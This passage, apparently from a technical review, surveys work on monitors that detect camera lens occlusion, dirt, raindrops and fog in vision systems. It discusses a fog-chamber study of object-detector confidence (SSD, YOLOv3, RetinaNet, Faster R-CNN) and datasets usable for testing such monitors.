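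*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for fixed surveillance cameras that is deliberately limited to a few faults, including coverings that remove texture from the picture. The monitor detected 66.7% of the covered-lens cases it was designed for and 1.6% of other covered-lens cases. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one every three hours.

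Much other work on lens faults still relies on simulation. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur and scratches to real driving images. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults such as dust on the image sensor and water inside the housing, and provides software that simulates faults.

### The older families on real frames

Becker et al. and Aher compared their own monitors with uncertainty, density and image-quality monitors only on artificially damaged images, so these alternatives lack tests like the manifold's. None of the results described here shows how well dropout, an ensemble, a normalizing flow or a general-purpose quality score separates real foggy, rainy or muddy frames from clean ones. The manifold and the health index have no results on real lens dirt either.

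The entropy study on COCO-O's weather photographs and Venkataramanan and colleagues' study of a quality predictor for road images both involve real bad weather, but neither tested how well a frame score separates degraded frames from clean ones.

The best-controlled evidence on detector confidence comes from an indoor fog chamber. Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, filmed a dummy car moving away from a camera, five times in clear air and five times in dense fog. The scene was the same each time, so a change in setting can't explain the results. Confidence stayed high in clear air, but in fog it began to fall after about 2.5 seconds for SSD and about 4 seconds for YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

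SSD stopped detecting the car after 5 seconds, so a monitor had no box whose uncertainty it could score. The two researchers could still see the car clearly until a little after 6 seconds. Most of the detectors gave low confidence in the first second or so, even in clear air, because the car was too close to fit in the picture. A monitor based on confidence could raise a false alarm during that time.

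The position of the box was less informative. For SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the predicted box's IoU with the true box stayed above 0.8 in fog for as long as the detector produced a box. An accurate estimate of positional uncertainty would therefore have stayed low as the car faded from view.

The same fog also harmed some detectors far more than others. Average precision fell from 0.999 to 0.807 for one version of RetinaNet and from 0.996 to 0.181 for one version of YOLOv3. A second RetinaNet, trained three times as long, fell to 0.515. An alarm for "dense fog" would thus mean a moderate loss for one detector and near-total failure for another. The experiment used only one object and one fog density, and Rothmeier and Huber did not test confidence as a monitor.

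Existing datasets could be used to test the older families directly on water drops. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) contains 8,190 images, 3,390 with drops on the lens or windscreen and 4,800 without. Soboleva and Shipitko used them to test a drop detector based on image gradients, but any frame score could be computed on both groups. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) controls the scene more closely. It pairs photographs taken with a still camera, first through a glass plate sprayed with water and then without the plate, by day and by night. The pairs were collected to train software that removes drops, but they would also show whether a monitor responds to the water or to the street behind it. For blockage by hand or clothing, *VIABench* (2026) provides videos filmed by blind people, with the start and end of each obstruction marked, so researchers could also measure how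 quickly a monitor responds.
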